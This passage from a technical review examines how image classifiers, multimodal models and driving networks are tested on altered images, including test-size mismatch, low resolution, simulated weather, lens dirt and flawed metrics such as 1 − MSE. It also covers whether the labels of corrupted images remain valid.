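During training, the usual program cuts a random rectangle out of each photograph and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. The rectangle may cover anything from about 8% of the picture to all of it. A small rectangle has to be enlarged more, so the objects in it look bigger. At test time the program instead shrinks the whole photograph and takes the central square, which shows objects at a more modest size. For a square photograph, the ratio of the two apparent sizes is

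r<sub>test</sub> / r<sub>train</sub> = σ · K<sub>image</sub> / K<sub>train</sub>

K<sub>train</sub> is the side of the training input, and K<sub>image</sub> is the side of the shrunken test photograph before cropping. In the standard procedure, K<sub>image</sub> / K<sub>train</sub> is about 1.15. The factor σ is the side of the random rectangle as a fraction of the photograph's side, and lies between 0.28 and 1. At the smallest σ, an object in the test is about a third of its training size (0.28 × 1.15 ≈ 0.32). On average, objects look about a fifth smaller in the test than in training (a ratio of about 0.80).

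A larger test input compensates for this by making the objects bigger again. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, in percent, at several test input sizes.

| Test input, pixels per side | Trained at 224 | Trained at 224, then fine-tuned for the test size | Trained at the test size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 29.4 | 41.7 | 63.2 |
| 128 | 65.4 | 67.7 | 73.3 |
| 224 | 77.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
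| 288 | 78.4 | 78.6 | – |
| 384 | 77.7 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| 448 | 76.6 | 78.4 | – |

Accuracy rises from 77.0% to 78.4% without retraining when the test input grows from 224 to 288 pixels. To check their explanation, Touvron and colleagues trained a network on random crops of a fixed size, which removes the random enlargement. For this network, the gain from a larger test input was 0.6 points instead of 1.4.

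Beyond 288 pixels, another effect dominates. ResNet-50 averages its internal values over a grid before its final layer. The grid has 7 by 7 cells for a 224-pixel input, 14 by 14 for 448 pixels and only 2 by 2 for 64 pixels. An average over four cells varies more than one over 49. At 64 pixels, 29.8% of the averaged values are exactly zero, compared with 0.5% at the normal size, and the share of values above 2 rises from 1.2% to 11.9%. The final layer makes more mistakes because it was trained on values with a different distribution.

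Touvron and colleagues corrected for this by fine-tuning the network, or briefly training it further, on images of the new size. They adjusted only the final layer and the batch normalisation just before it. This works well for large inputs, raising accuracy at 384 pixels to 79.0%. In 2019 a much larger network, pre-trained on 940 million images, reached 86.4% on ImageNet with this method, a record at the time.

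Fine-tuning recovers much less at small sizes. The network loses 47.6 percentage points of accuracy when the input shrinks from 224 to 64 pixels, and fine-tuning restores 12.3 of them. But a network trained at 64 pixels from the start reaches 63.2%, so images of that size still contain enough detail to classify most of the photographs. This is 13.8 points below the network trained and tested at 224 pixels. The other 33.8 points of the loss come from testing a network on images of a size it wasn't trained on. A tester who shrinks the images without retraining the network therefore measures mainly this mismatch, and could easily blame the camera for a loss that retraining would remove.

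Wang and colleagues trained a single network for several input sizes, with shared filters but separate batch normalisation for each size. Training ResNet-18 on 224-pixel and 96-pixel images together raised accuracy by 1.6 points at 224 pixels and lowered it by 0.8 at 96 pixels, compared with networks trained for one size. This fits the apparent-size explanation, that objects look larger in training than in testing. Adding 96-pixel images makes the training objects smaller on average, which narrows the gap for the 224-pixel test, while adding 224-pixel images makes them larger and widens the gap for the 96-pixel test.

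On 5.2% of all the validation images, the network trained for 96 pixels was right and the one trained for 192 was wrong. Some of this disagreement would occur between any two separately trained networks, but it means that a fall in accuracy is a net figure, equal to the number of images that become wrong minus the smaller number that become right.

Small changes in scale can also alter individual predictions. Hendrycks and Dietterich made short sequences in which a photograph gradually changes in scale, and ResNet-18's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. Touvron and colleagues increased the test input size one pixel at a time and found that overall accuracy dropped suddenly at multiples of 32, where the internal grid changes size, with a large drop just after 256 pixels. They used only multiples of 32 in their experiments, which is a sensible rule for anyone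 comparing input sizes.

### Missing detail in LR0.FM

LR0.FM keeps the input size fixed and removes only detail. Pathak and colleagues tested 66 backbones (individual versions) from ten families of foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on pairs of images and captions. The 15 datasets include ImageNet and four variants of it, along with satellite images and pictures of pets, food, cars, aircraft and textures.

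None of the models had a final layer trained for these classes. The tester writes each class name into phrases such as "a photo of a [label]", and the model turns the phrases and the image into lists of numbers. The model then predicts the class whose list best matches the image's. For ImageNet, the tester uses 80 phrases per class, including one about a low-resolution photo, so the procedure already makes some allowance for poor pictures.

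Pathak and colleagues reduced the images to 128, 64, 32 and 16 pixels, then enlarged them to the model's normal input size. The table shows the average accuracy in percent over the 15 datasets for two backbones of about 150 million parameters.

| Images reduced to | EVA-CLIP B/16 | MetaCLIP B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| No reduction (224 pixels) | 69.6 | 69.4 |
| 128 pixels | 68.8 | 68.5 |
| 64 pixels | 65.2 | 62.9 |
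| 32 pixels | 53.5 | 47.0 |
| 16 pixels | 28.1 | 23.4 |

Accuracy hardly changes at 128 pixels, starts to fall noticeably at 64 and drops sharply below 32. The two models are almost equal on full-size images but 6.5 points apart at 32 pixels, so a buyer could not have used clean accuracy to choose between them for low-resolution images. Testing on ImageNet-C would not have shown the whole curve, because even its strongest pixelation leaves 56 pixels per side.

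How much detail a network needs also depends on what it has to recognise. EVA-CLIP B/16 still classifies 82.5% of pet photographs correctly at 32 pixels and 51.8% at 16, far above its average over all the datasets. Many errors at very low resolution are confusions between similar classes, such as a vulture classified as a bald eagle. An application that only has to tell birds from aircraft might lose much less accuracy than the networks do in these tests.

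The best-supported general finding is that larger backbones keep more of their accuracy on average. Hendrycks and Dietterich found the same tendency on ImageNet-C with older networks. But a larger model does not always do better. Among the CLIP models, a convolutional network with 623 million parameters keeps on average 44% of its full-resolution accuracy at 32 pixels, while a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) with 150 million keeps 53%. Training data also matters. Models trained on DataComp-1B generally do better than those trained on LAION-2B, even though LAION-2B has over 500 million more image–caption pairs.

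Pathak and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning makes models less robust to low resolution, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from two model families, ALBEF and BLIP, whose fine-tuned versions do worse on satellite images and aircraft types. Several of these fine-tuned versions classify only 4.8% to 6.1% of the aircraft images correctly even at full resolution, where guessing among the 100 classes would give 1%, so their results are weak evidence of how losing detail affects accuracy. The finding also concerns general fine-tuning for other purposes, so it does not contradict Touvron and colleagues, who fine-tuned their network for the size of image it would receive.

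Models with a higher native input resolution also tend to be less robust. The CLIP model ViT-L/14 keeps 63.4% of its full-resolution accuracy at 32 pixels, while the version with a 336-pixel input keeps 61.1%. Pathak and colleagues suspect that the extra interpolation is the cause, since a 16-pixel image must be enlarged 21-fold in each direction to reach 336 pixels but only 14-fold to reach 224. The difference is small, and the 336-pixel version may still be as accurate or more accurate on the reduced images if its full-resolution accuracy is higher.

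Super-resolution software, which reconstructs plausible detail in a small image, lowered accuracy in this test. At 16 pixels, EVA-CLIP averaged 25.0% with simple enlargement and between 8.8% and 20.9% with five super-resolution methods. Pathak and colleagues had more success with a small set of extra parameters that they trained on pairs of sharp and reduced images. These raised MetaCLIP's accuracy at 16 pixels from 23.4% to 30.2% but lowered it by 1.5 points on full-size images, a trade-off that may not be worthwhile if most images are good.

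### Current multimodal models

Multimodal models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT answer questions about images in words. The online service for each model resizes images to fit its limits before the model receives them, and the user normally doesn't see this step. Vohra and Xu (2026) worked out these limits for seven models in *Know When to Zoom*. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 receive a photograph of 4000 by 3000 pixels as one of 2212 by 1659. By default, the two OpenAI models they tested receive it at full size, but the service rejects a photograph of 7680 by 4320 pixels.

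To measure the loss, Vohra and Xu printed random five-character codes on plain grey images and found the letter height at which a model read half the codes correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed letters 4.2 pixels tall on an image 1,024 pixels wide, and 12.0 pixels tall on one 8,000 pixels wide. To test whether shrinking explained this, they compared Claude's older limit with its newer one, which keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side. If shrinking were the whole explanation, letters would have to be 1.74 times as tall under the older limit. On the largest image the measured ratio was close to this, at 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet. On the next largest it was only about 1.55, so shrinking may not be the whole explanation.

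The same loss affects real photographs. On 601 questions about small objects, cutting each photograph into up to nine tiles and sending these with an overview raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 11.1 to 14.5 points. The photographs already contained the detail, and the models could use it once they received it. GPT-6.1 Sol also improved, from 50.7% to 83.7%, but this was because tiling avoided rejections, which Vohra and Xu had counted as wrong answers.

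The models could also reply that the image did not show enough detail, which was scored as wrong too. When a detail was lost, the Claude and Gemini models gave this reply about half the time, but Gemini gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of these cases and Claude in only 5% to 9%. For many applications this difference matters more than a few points of accuracy, so a tester should count "not enough detail" replies separately from wrong answers.

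ImageNet photographs are typically about 500 pixels wide, small enough that these services pass them on without shrinking them. A test on ImageNet would therefore not measure the loss of detail when the services shrink a large photograph.

Researchers have also carried the ImageNet-C approach over to multimodal models. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adapts its corruptions into a fixed test procedure, and Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-R1*, report that such models struggle with extreme damage. The size of the effect is harder to establish. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) gives one model's accuracy on questions about photographs at three severities:

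| Corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 59.3% | 59.8% | 55.3% |
| JPEG compression | 57.6% | 58.6% | 58.1% |
| Overexposure | 56.8% | 58.6% | 60.5% |

Stronger overexposure is unlikely to make questions easier, so the rise of 3.7 points probably reflects chance or differences between the sets of questions. The fall under strong blur is only slightly larger and may have the same causes. The breakdown has no column for undamaged images, so an accuracy drop can't be calculated. These results don't cover recognition of the ImageNet classes, so they can't extend the LR0.FM curve to current models. A tester who needs that curve has to reduce the images to several sizes, run the model on each, and record the size at which the service passes them to the model.

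## Testing on driving images with patches and changed lighting

The altered driving frames that Li and colleagues used originated with DeepXplore, a tool that Pei and colleagues built to search for failures. The meaning of an average over these frames depends on how the tool alters them.

### How DeepXplore alters a frame

Pei and colleagues tested three versions of DAVE-2, an Nvidia network that predicts a steering angle from a camera image. DAVE-orig copies Nvidia's design. DAVE-norminit removes one normalisation layer and starts training from rescaled random weights. DAVE-dropout has fewer layers but adds dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training.

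The search starts from an unaltered frame on which the three networks agree and picks one network at random. It then repeats four steps:

1. Compute a gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that would move the chosen network away from the shared prediction while the other two keep it.
2. Reduce the gradient to one of three permitted alterations.
3. Apply a small step of that alteration to the frame.
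4. Run the networks again and stop if they disagree, for instance because one steers left and another right.

| Alteration | Condition it stands for | Permitted change | What the gradient decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Stronger or weaker light | The same amount added to every pixel, or subtracted from it | Whether the frame gets brighter or darker |
| One rectangle | Someone blocking part of the camera | Changes only inside the rectangle, which can lie anywhere | The change to each pixel inside it |
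| Small black squares | Dirt on the lens | Darkening only, at several positions | Whether to darken a square or skip it |

Each pixel inside the single rectangle can get brighter or darker independently of the others, so the rectangle may become a patch of noise tuned to the networks being tested rather than something that looks like an object in front of the lens.

The lighting change is much simpler. It shifts every pixel by the same amount, except where pixels reach pure black or white. The search therefore amounts to trying brighter or darker versions of a frame until the networks disagree. Only the range of valid pixel values limits the total size of the change.

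Pei and colleagues counted disagreements between the networks using only the lighting change. From 2,000 starting frames, they found 1,720 disagreements for DAVE-orig, 1,866 for DAVE-norminit and 1,930 for DAVE-dropout. Most frames evidently have some brightness at which the networks disagree. Like the counts on MNIST, these are not error rates, because they don't measure how far that brightness is from normal. The search also misses any failure that all three networks share, such as steering off the road in the same direction in a dark image, because it detects only disagreements.

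Subtracting a constant is also a crude model of weaker light. Halving the light roughly halves the values that a sensor records, so values of 50 and 200 become 25 and 100. Subtracting 60 turns them into 0 and 140, which removes detail from the shadows but keeps the full contrast in bright areas. A real camera would also lengthen its exposure, which adds blur, or amplify the signal, which adds noise.

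### Whether Li and colleagues searched for their images

Li and colleagues write that they altered the frames with "the two methods used by DeepXplore", but they don't say whether a gradient search chose the brightness and patch positions for each frame or whether they fixed these settings beforehand. Their description of the patches also combines two of DeepXplore's alterations. They mention small rectangles, which Pei and colleagues used to simulate dirt on the lens, but say the patches simulate an attacker blocking the camera, for which Pei and colleagues used a single rectangle.

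The lighting results make it unlikely that Li and colleagues ran a full search. Pei and colleagues found disagreements between networks from most of their starting frames, while the lighting change used by Li and colleagues raised the mean squared error of DAVE-orig by only 6%. Darkening each frame until the network failed would probably have raised the error much more. This evidence is indirect, however, since a search can stop at a small disagreement.

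The patches are harder to judge because they doubled DAVE-dropout's error. If a search had used that network's gradient to place them, the images would have been chosen to make DAVE-dropout fail, and comparing it with DAVE-orig would be unfair. A repeat of the experiment should fix the brightness change and the number and size of the patches in advance, place the patches at random, and test every network on the same images.

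### The driving results

Li and colleagues report the accuracy of the two steering networks as 1 − MSE, where MSE is the mean squared error. The table also gives the MSE and how much higher it is than on the original frames.

| Network | Frames | 1 − MSE | MSE | Rise in MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-orig | Original | 90.4% | 0.096 | – |
| DAVE-orig | Patches | 88.3% | 0.117 | 22% |
| DAVE-orig | Changed lighting | 89.8% | 0.102 | 6% |
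| DAVE-dropout | Original | 91.8% | 0.082 | – |
| DAVE-dropout | Patches | 83.5% | 0.165 | 101% |
| DAVE-dropout | Changed lighting | 88.5% | 0.115 | 40% |

When DAVE-dropout's score falls from 91.8% to 83.5%, its mean squared error (MSE) doubles. Its typical steering error, measured by the square root of the MSE, rises by about 42%, from 0.29 to 0.41.

DAVE-dropout does better than the other network on the original frames but worse under both alterations, so choosing by clean scores alone would mean picking the network that copes less well with dirt and changed light. But Li and colleagues tested only one trained copy of each design, so this doesn't show that dropout or smaller size causes the weakness.

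DAVE-orig averaged 86.9% on 30 random sets of 100 patched frames, 1.4 points below its score on all the patched frames. If the steering errors followed a bell curve, an average over 3,000 random frames would typically differ from the full result by only about 0.3 points. The larger gap suggests that a small number of frames have very large errors and that the average depends on how many of them are in the sample. Those frames matter most for a car, so a tester should report the largest errors, or the share of frames whose error exceeds some limit, along with the mean.

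### Why 1 − MSE is not an accuracy

A value of 90% for 1 − MSE means an average squared error of 0.1, but Li and colleagues don't give the unit of the angles. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who tested other steering networks from the same Udacity challenge, divided the angle of the front wheels by its maximum of 25 degrees, so that all angles lay between −1 and 1. On that scale, DAVE-dropout's typical clean error of 0.29 would be about 7 degrees at the front wheels. If the angles were in radians, it would be about 16 degrees.

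Changing the unit can even make the score, 1 − MSE, negative. One unit on Tian and colleagues' scale is 25 degrees, so expressing the same errors in degrees multiplies the MSE by 25², or 625. DAVE-dropout's clean MSE of 0.082 would become about 51, and its score would be about −5,000%, although the network would steer exactly as before. The score looks like a percentage only because the errors are small in the chosen unit.

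The score also rewards a network that ignores the road. Most driving is nearly straight, so always predicting an angle of zero gives a small squared error on most frames. The MSE of this baseline is the average of the squared recorded angles:

MSE<sub>straight</sub> = (1/n) · Σ y<sub>i</sub>²

where y<sub>i</sub> is the angle that the human driver applied in frame i. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the angle is 0 on 90% of the frames and 0.5 to the left or right on the other 10%. The baseline then has an MSE of 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 and a score of 97.5%, although it would leave the road at the first bend.

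Neither Li and colleagues nor Pei and colleagues report this baseline for the Udacity test frames, but always steering straight ahead would probably beat DAVE-orig, one of their networks. DAVE-orig has a clean MSE of 0.096, so it does better than the baseline only if the recorded angles have a root mean square above 0.31. On the scale Tian and colleagues use, that is about 7.7 degrees at the front wheels. At that angle, a car with 2.8 metres between its axles follows a circle with a radius of about 20 metres, roughly as tight as a street corner. The Udacity frames show highways and residential roads, so their average bend can hardly be that tight.

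If the unit is instead a radian of steering-wheel rotation, 0.31 corresponds to only about one degree at the front wheels of a typical car, and the network may well beat the baseline. The published percentages aren't enough to tell which unit was used.

Dividing by the baseline removes both problems:

1 − MSE / MSE<sub>straight</sub>

This score is 100% for perfect predictions and 0% for a network that does no better than driving straight ahead. Changing the unit of the angles multiplies the network's error and the baseline error by the same factor, so the score stays the same. In the invented example, a network with an MSE of 0.010 would score 99% on 1 − MSE but 60% on this scale. A tester can calculate the baseline error from the recorded angles alone.

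### Two clean scores for the same network

Pei and colleagues also used 1 − MSE, but they reported much higher scores on unaltered images than Li and colleagues did for networks with the same names and a test set of the same size.

| Network | Clean MSE, Pei and colleagues | Clean MSE, Li and colleagues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-orig | 0.0009 (99.91%) | 0.096 (90.4%) | About 107 |
| DAVE-dropout | 0.0004 (99.96%) | 0.082 (91.8%) | About 205 |

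A different unit can't be the whole explanation, though it would be the simplest. Changing the unit multiplies every network's MSE by the same factor, but the error of DAVE-orig grows about 107-fold and that of DAVE-dropout about 205-fold. Rounding can't account for this difference, since the two ratios are still about 113 and 181 with the rounding errors at their most favourable.

The weights, the frames or the preparation of the images must therefore differ as well. Different weights are a plausible cause, because LeNet-1's accuracy on unaltered MNIST digits also differs between the two groups. Pei and colleagues report 98.33%, while Li and colleagues, who trained their own LeNet networks, report 93.1%. For driving, however, Li and colleagues say they used pre-trained networks. Neither paper gives enough detail to identify the cause.

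The two papers' clean scores for DAVE-orig differ by 9.5 points, more than four times the loss from patches. Anyone who compared the clean score from one paper with the altered score from the other would mistake this gap for an effect of dirt or light. A tester should measure both scores with the same weights, program and frames. Li and colleagues reported both, so the increases in MSE within their table are still usable, even though the level of the error is unexplained.

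### A tolerance for each frame

An average doesn't identify the frames on which a network fails, and for steering it is hard to say what counts as a failure, since a driver can safely take a bend at slightly different angles. Tian and colleagues addressed this in DeepTest, a testing tool that accepts a prediction on an altered frame if

(y − p)² ≤ λ · MSE<sub>original</sub>

Here y is the steering angle the human driver applied, p is the network's prediction on the altered frame, and MSE<sub>original</sub> is the same network's mean squared error on the unaltered frames. The constant λ sets the tolerance. Lowering it catches more dangerous errors but also flags more harmless deviations.

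Tian and colleagues tested three networks that had done well in the Udacity challenge. The networks' errors on unaltered images imply the following tolerances, converted to degrees at the front wheels.

| Network | Clean MSE | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | 0.05 | 5.6° | 12.5° | 17.7° |
| Chauffeur | 0.06 | 6.1° | 13.7° | 19.4° |
| Epoch | 0.10 | 7.9° | 17.7° | 25.0° |

The rule is most lenient with the least accurate network. At λ = 10, Epoch could turn the wheels fully to one side on a straight road and still pass. The rule can therefore help find frames on which one network does unusually badly, but counts for different networks aren't comparable. To compare networks, a tester would have to set the same limit in degrees for all of them, preferably based on lane width.

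Some unaltered frames break the rule too. MSE<sub>original</sub> is an average, so up to 1/λ of the unaltered frames (20% at λ = 5) can have a squared error of at least λ times that average. A tester should count only the frames that pass before the alteration and fail after it. This problem was probably small in the tests of Tian and colleagues, because the altered frames that broke the rule had an MSE of 0.41, while their originals had an MSE of only 0.035.

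The number of reported errors depends heavily on λ. The table gives the total for the three networks. "Simple alterations" are single changes, such as adjusting brightness or contrast, blurring, or rotating the image slightly.

| λ | Simple alterations | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 |
| 2 | 6,778 | 2,650 | 6,503 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 1,483 | 5,452 |
| 5 | 330 | 741 | 4,448 |
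| 10 | 3 | 63 | 2,801 |

Between λ = 1 and λ = 10, the errors under simple alterations all but disappear, while those under fog fall by about two thirds. Fog evidently causes many very large errors, and almost all of them come from one network: at λ = 5, Rambo accounts for 4,112 of the 4,448. (The running text of the paper swaps the totals for rain and fog, but the figures for the individual networks add up to those in the table.)

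Rambo's design may explain this. It receives the differences between three consecutive frames instead of the frames themselves. Adding the same brightness to all three frames leaves these differences unchanged, and Rambo has 15 brightness errors at λ = 5, compared with 97 for Chauffeur. Fog lowers the contrast, which weakens the differences Rambo depends on. A good result under a uniform brightness change is therefore not evidence that a network copes with fog.

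DeepTest's brightness test adds a constant to every pixel, as DeepXplore's lighting change does, but it uses ten fixed values from 10 to 100. Fixed values make it possible to calculate an error rate, but all ten brighten the image, so the test doesn't cover darker conditions.

Tian and colleagues also filtered the simple alterations, counting errors only for alterations and strengths at which the network's overall MSE stayed within a margin ε of its clean value. This makes sense for rotation, because a frame turned by 30 degrees may require a different steering angle. But a brighter frame requires the same angle as the original, so for brightness the filter discards the strengths that increase the network's error the most. At λ = 5, widening ε from 0.01 to 0.05 raises the count from 95 to 641. The total of 330 in the table uses ε = 0.03, so it understates how often strong changes in brightness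 or contrast cause errors.

The average errors are easier to interpret than the counts. Epoch's MSE was 0.10 on the original frames, 0.13 with artificial rain and 0.18 with artificial fog. After retraining on frames that included rain and fog, its MSE fell to 0.07 with rain and 0.10 with fog. Tian and colleagues randomly divided the frames of a single recording between training and testing, so many test frames probably had near-identical neighbours in the training set. The improvement could be much smaller on a new road.

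### Simulated weather in RoboDriveBench

Newer test sets replace the uniform changes with simulated weather and camera faults, and some replace the steering angle with a planned path. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoboDriveBench, which alters 5,689 frames from nuScenes, a collection of recorded street scenes. It simulates darkness, excess brightness, fog, snow, rain and motion blur at three severities. In every condition except darkness, it also alters the data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Five more tests corrupt the text instructions given to driving systems that use a language model.

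The tested systems predict where the car will be over the next three seconds. Liao and colleagues report the average distance in metres between the predicted path and the path the human driver took, and the share of predicted paths that collide with something. Both measures are computed from recorded data and do not show whether such errors predict crashes.

The same alteration can change the two scores by very different amounts. UniAD, a camera-based system without a language model, had an average path error of 0.66 metres on the original frames and 0.82 metres on the brightened ones, a rise of 24%. Its collision rate quadrupled, from 0.13% to 0.52%. As with the squared steering errors, an average distance changes little when a few paths go badly wrong. However, the collision rates are based on few cases, because 0.13% of 5,689 frames is only about seven.

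Averaging over severities can also hide a sudden failure. Liao and colleagues' own system, which uses cameras, lidar and radar, gave these results in simulated darkness:

| Darkness | Average path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 m | 0.14% |
| Easy | 0.39 m | 0.14% |
| Medium | 0.40 m | 0.14% |
| Hard | 0.91 m | 0.46% |

The average path error over the three severities is 0.57 metres, which is not close to the error at any one of them. The system is unaffected up to some point between medium and hard, and then its error more than doubles, even though the lidar data are intact. An engineer needs to know how dark the hard setting is compared with an unlit road at night, but the setting is a parameter of an image-editing library, so someone would first have to match it to real night recordings.

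### Camera faults in DRIVE-C

*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) starts with ten clean clips of about four seconds each, newly recorded with an action camera behind the windshield of a car in Michigan. Three were filmed at night. Aher applied 12 corruptions, each at five severities, to every clip, producing 600 altered clips.

These corruptions test separately the causes that DeepXplore's lighting change combines. Underexposure reduces all pixel values by a common factor, low light also amplifies the sensor noise, and glare spreads light from a bright source. Lens occlusion imitates water drops or debris. Because the clips are continuous video, they are also suitable for testing networks that use several frames at once, such as Rambo.

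DRIVE-C has no labels for objects or road areas, so a tester can't directly calculate an object detector's accuracy from it. The tester can count the differences between the detector's outputs on a clean clip and its altered version, but this misses mistakes that occur in both. The 76,800 altered frames also come from only ten short scenes, so the large number of frames is weak evidence that a result carries over to other roads.

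The only published result is for a network that estimates how badly an image is damaged, not one that drives. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with a "sensor health" index. They tracked the severity of underexposure well (0.77) but not the severity of sensor noise (−0.16). Aher calculates the index from the type and severity of the corruption, so the correlation measures how well the network recovers those settings, not how dangerous the damage is for a car.

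### Photographed dirt in PriorEye

Real dirt on a lens rarely looks like a black square. It sits too close to the lens to be in focus, so it has soft edges and lets some light through. A simple formula covers both cases:

altered pixel = (1 − α) · x + α · d

where x is the original pixel, d is the colour of the dirt and α is its opacity at that point. A black square has α = 1 and d = 0, so it deletes everything behind it and adds two sharp edges in each direction. A smear of mud has values of α between 0 and 1 that change gradually across the image.

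In *PriorEye*, Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini (2026) altered driving images with transparent overlays captured with a real camera. They blended in frost, mud and fingerprints, and added the brightness of handprints to the pixels. They tested GTRS-Dense, a network that chooses among candidate paths, with and without their addition, which supplies stored street-level photographs of the route ahead. The score, out of 100, combines measures including collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort.

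| Overlay | GTRS-Dense | With stored photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| Fingerprints | 40.0 | 45.1 |
| Handprints | 40.3 | 45.4 |
| Frost | 34.6 | 38.1 |
| Mild mud | 42.3 | 47.9 |
| Heavy mud | 21.0 | 32.8 |

Heavy mud lowers GTRS-Dense's score by 23.9 points and mild mud by only 2.6, so a statement about "dirt on the lens" means little unless it gives the amount of dirt. Fingerprints, which a driver might not notice, lower the score more than mild mud does. The stored photographs reduce the loss from heavy mud to 15.8 points, which makes sense because mud on the car's camera doesn't affect them.

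The overlays have realistic shapes, but they come from a different camera, and the same smear looks different through another lens or aperture. An engineer can measure the dirt on the car's own camera by taking two pictures through the dirty lens, one of a black surface and one of a white surface. The black picture gives α · d, and the difference between the two pictures gives 1 − α, if pixel values are proportional to the light and the lighting stays the same. These two quantities are enough to apply the measured dirt to every frame in the test set.

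## Checking that the altered images are a valid and unseen test

Before reading any score, a tester should check that the original label is still correct for the altered image and that the network did not train on the same kind of alteration. If the label is wrong, correct predictions are counted as errors. Training on the same kind of alteration makes the score a poor guide to how the network would perform on an unfamiliar one.

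### Whether the label survives

An alteration can make a label wrong by turning one object into another, as with the noisy 4 that looked like a 9. It can also remove so much of the image that no object can be identified.

The size of an alteration is a poor guide to whether an image keeps its true class. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, call an alteration safe if it preserves the true class and unsafe if it doesn't. They altered a photograph of rose hips in four ways, each with the same maximum change to any pixel (240 on a scale of 0 to 255). The picture still shows rose hips after Gaussian noise, motion blur or a change in saturation, but it belongs to another class after the fourth alteration.

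Their own measure takes the direction of the change into account. A direction u is unsafe if moving the image x far enough along it changes the true class. The threat of an alteration δ is the largest value, over all unsafe directions, of

max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u)

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ moves the image along u, and g(x, u) is the distance to the point where the class changes. A value near 1 means that the alteration goes nearly all the way to another class in some direction. Nobody knows the true boundaries between classes, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the unsafe directions from training images of other classes.

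This helps when altering an image changes its correct label, but not when the altered image no longer has one. The definition assumes that every image has one true class, but nobody could name the class of a photograph blurred to an even grey. Testers need people to look at the images to find such cases.

The simplest method is to look at the images. Mu and Gilmer did this for MNIST-C and also published a random sample of the digits that their plain network got wrong. They report that a person can easily read a majority of the misclassified digits. Inspecting the errors is efficient because an unreadable digit matters most when it is counted as the network's mistake. But "a majority" could mean 55% or 95%, so the reader can't tell how much of the error rate is the network's fault.

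A better check is to show people a random sample of altered images without the labels, since people can more easily see a 7 in a smudge if they have been told it is a 7. The sample has to cover each corruption and severity separately. Even if people name all 100 images in a sample correctly, up to about 3% of the full set could still be unrecognisable, at the 95% confidence level.

### Human trials

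*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human performance to set the limit for the test. About 2,000 people tried to recognise cars in photographs with eight kinds of alteration. The resulting requirement is that a change that does not affect people's decisions should not affect the network's either.

Hu and colleagues express this limit as an amount of visible damage, because the same program setting can have opposite effects on different images. Extra brightness makes objects harder to see in a bright picture but easier to see in a dark one. They use visual information fidelity (VIF), which compares an altered image with its original and estimates how much visual information is left. The visible damage is essentially

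Δ<sub>v</sub> = max(0, 1 − VIF)

and runs from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (nothing left). For artificial frost, they found that a network's accuracy should not fall as long as Δ<sub>v</sub> is at most 0.84. A tester can calculate Δ<sub>v</sub> for every altered image and leave out those above the limit. The method works for noise, blur and lighting but not for shifts or rotations.

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended this to 14 corruptions and 7,718 participants. Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 categories. The trial produced about 70,000 answers on altered images and 50,000 on originals. No network matched people over the whole range of damage, though a few were slightly better at particular levels. The five fixed severities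 of ImageNet-C covered only part of that range. The short viewing time makes the trial a cautious check of the labels. If people recognise the object, the label is still valid, but if they don't, they might have recognised it with more time.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used existing human data to put different distortions on a common scale:

score = (l<sub>distorted</sub> − l<sub>undistorted</sub>) / s<sub>undistorted</sub>

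Here l is the average of people's accuracies after a logit transformation, ln(p / (1 − p)), and s is the standard deviation of the transformed accuracies on undistorted images. A score of −5 means that people did five standard deviations worse than usual. Blur and noise with the same score are equally hard for people, which may not be true of blur and noise with the same severity number.

People did better than guessing in 54 of the 65 conditions that Xu and colleagues examined. They place the conditions in which people were at chance in the most extreme group on their scale, and suggest that these are of less interest because the images contain little or nothing recognisable. But above-chance performance is weak evidence that the labels are valid. With 16 categories, guessing gives 6.25% accuracy, so people could be reliably above chance at 15% and still fail to recognise most of the images.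 A tester should report the share of images that people recognise, not just whether it exceeds chance.

### Leaving out severity 5

ImageNet-C has this problem at its highest severity. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) used it in *SWORDBENCH* to test methods for removing a concept, such as noise, from a network's internal representation of an image. They left out severity 5 because the damage often obscures the object and makes classification impractical. The network CLIP also lost the most accuracy at this level, where the images are least valid. They based the exclusion on looking at examples and report no human trial that would show how many images are affected.

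*WISE-ATTA* (2026), which studies when a person should supply a label to an adapting network, follows earlier work in reporting ImageNet-C results only at severity 5. These results can still show which of two methods does better on the same images, but they are a poor measure of how often a network fails to recognize something that a person can see.

The difference can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network gets 55% of the images right at some severity, that people can't recognise a quarter of the images, and that the network gets 4% of that quarter right. Its accuracy on the recognisable images is then

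(0.55 − 0.25 × 0.04) / 0.75 = 72%

The errors on the other quarter don't count against the network, because nobody can recognise what those pictures show. They still matter to whoever runs the camera. If a muddy lens makes a quarter of the pictures unrecognisable, the system will fail on them whatever network it uses, and the remedy is to clean the lens. A tester should therefore report both figures, 55% for the system and 72% for the network.

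### Training on all corruptions but one

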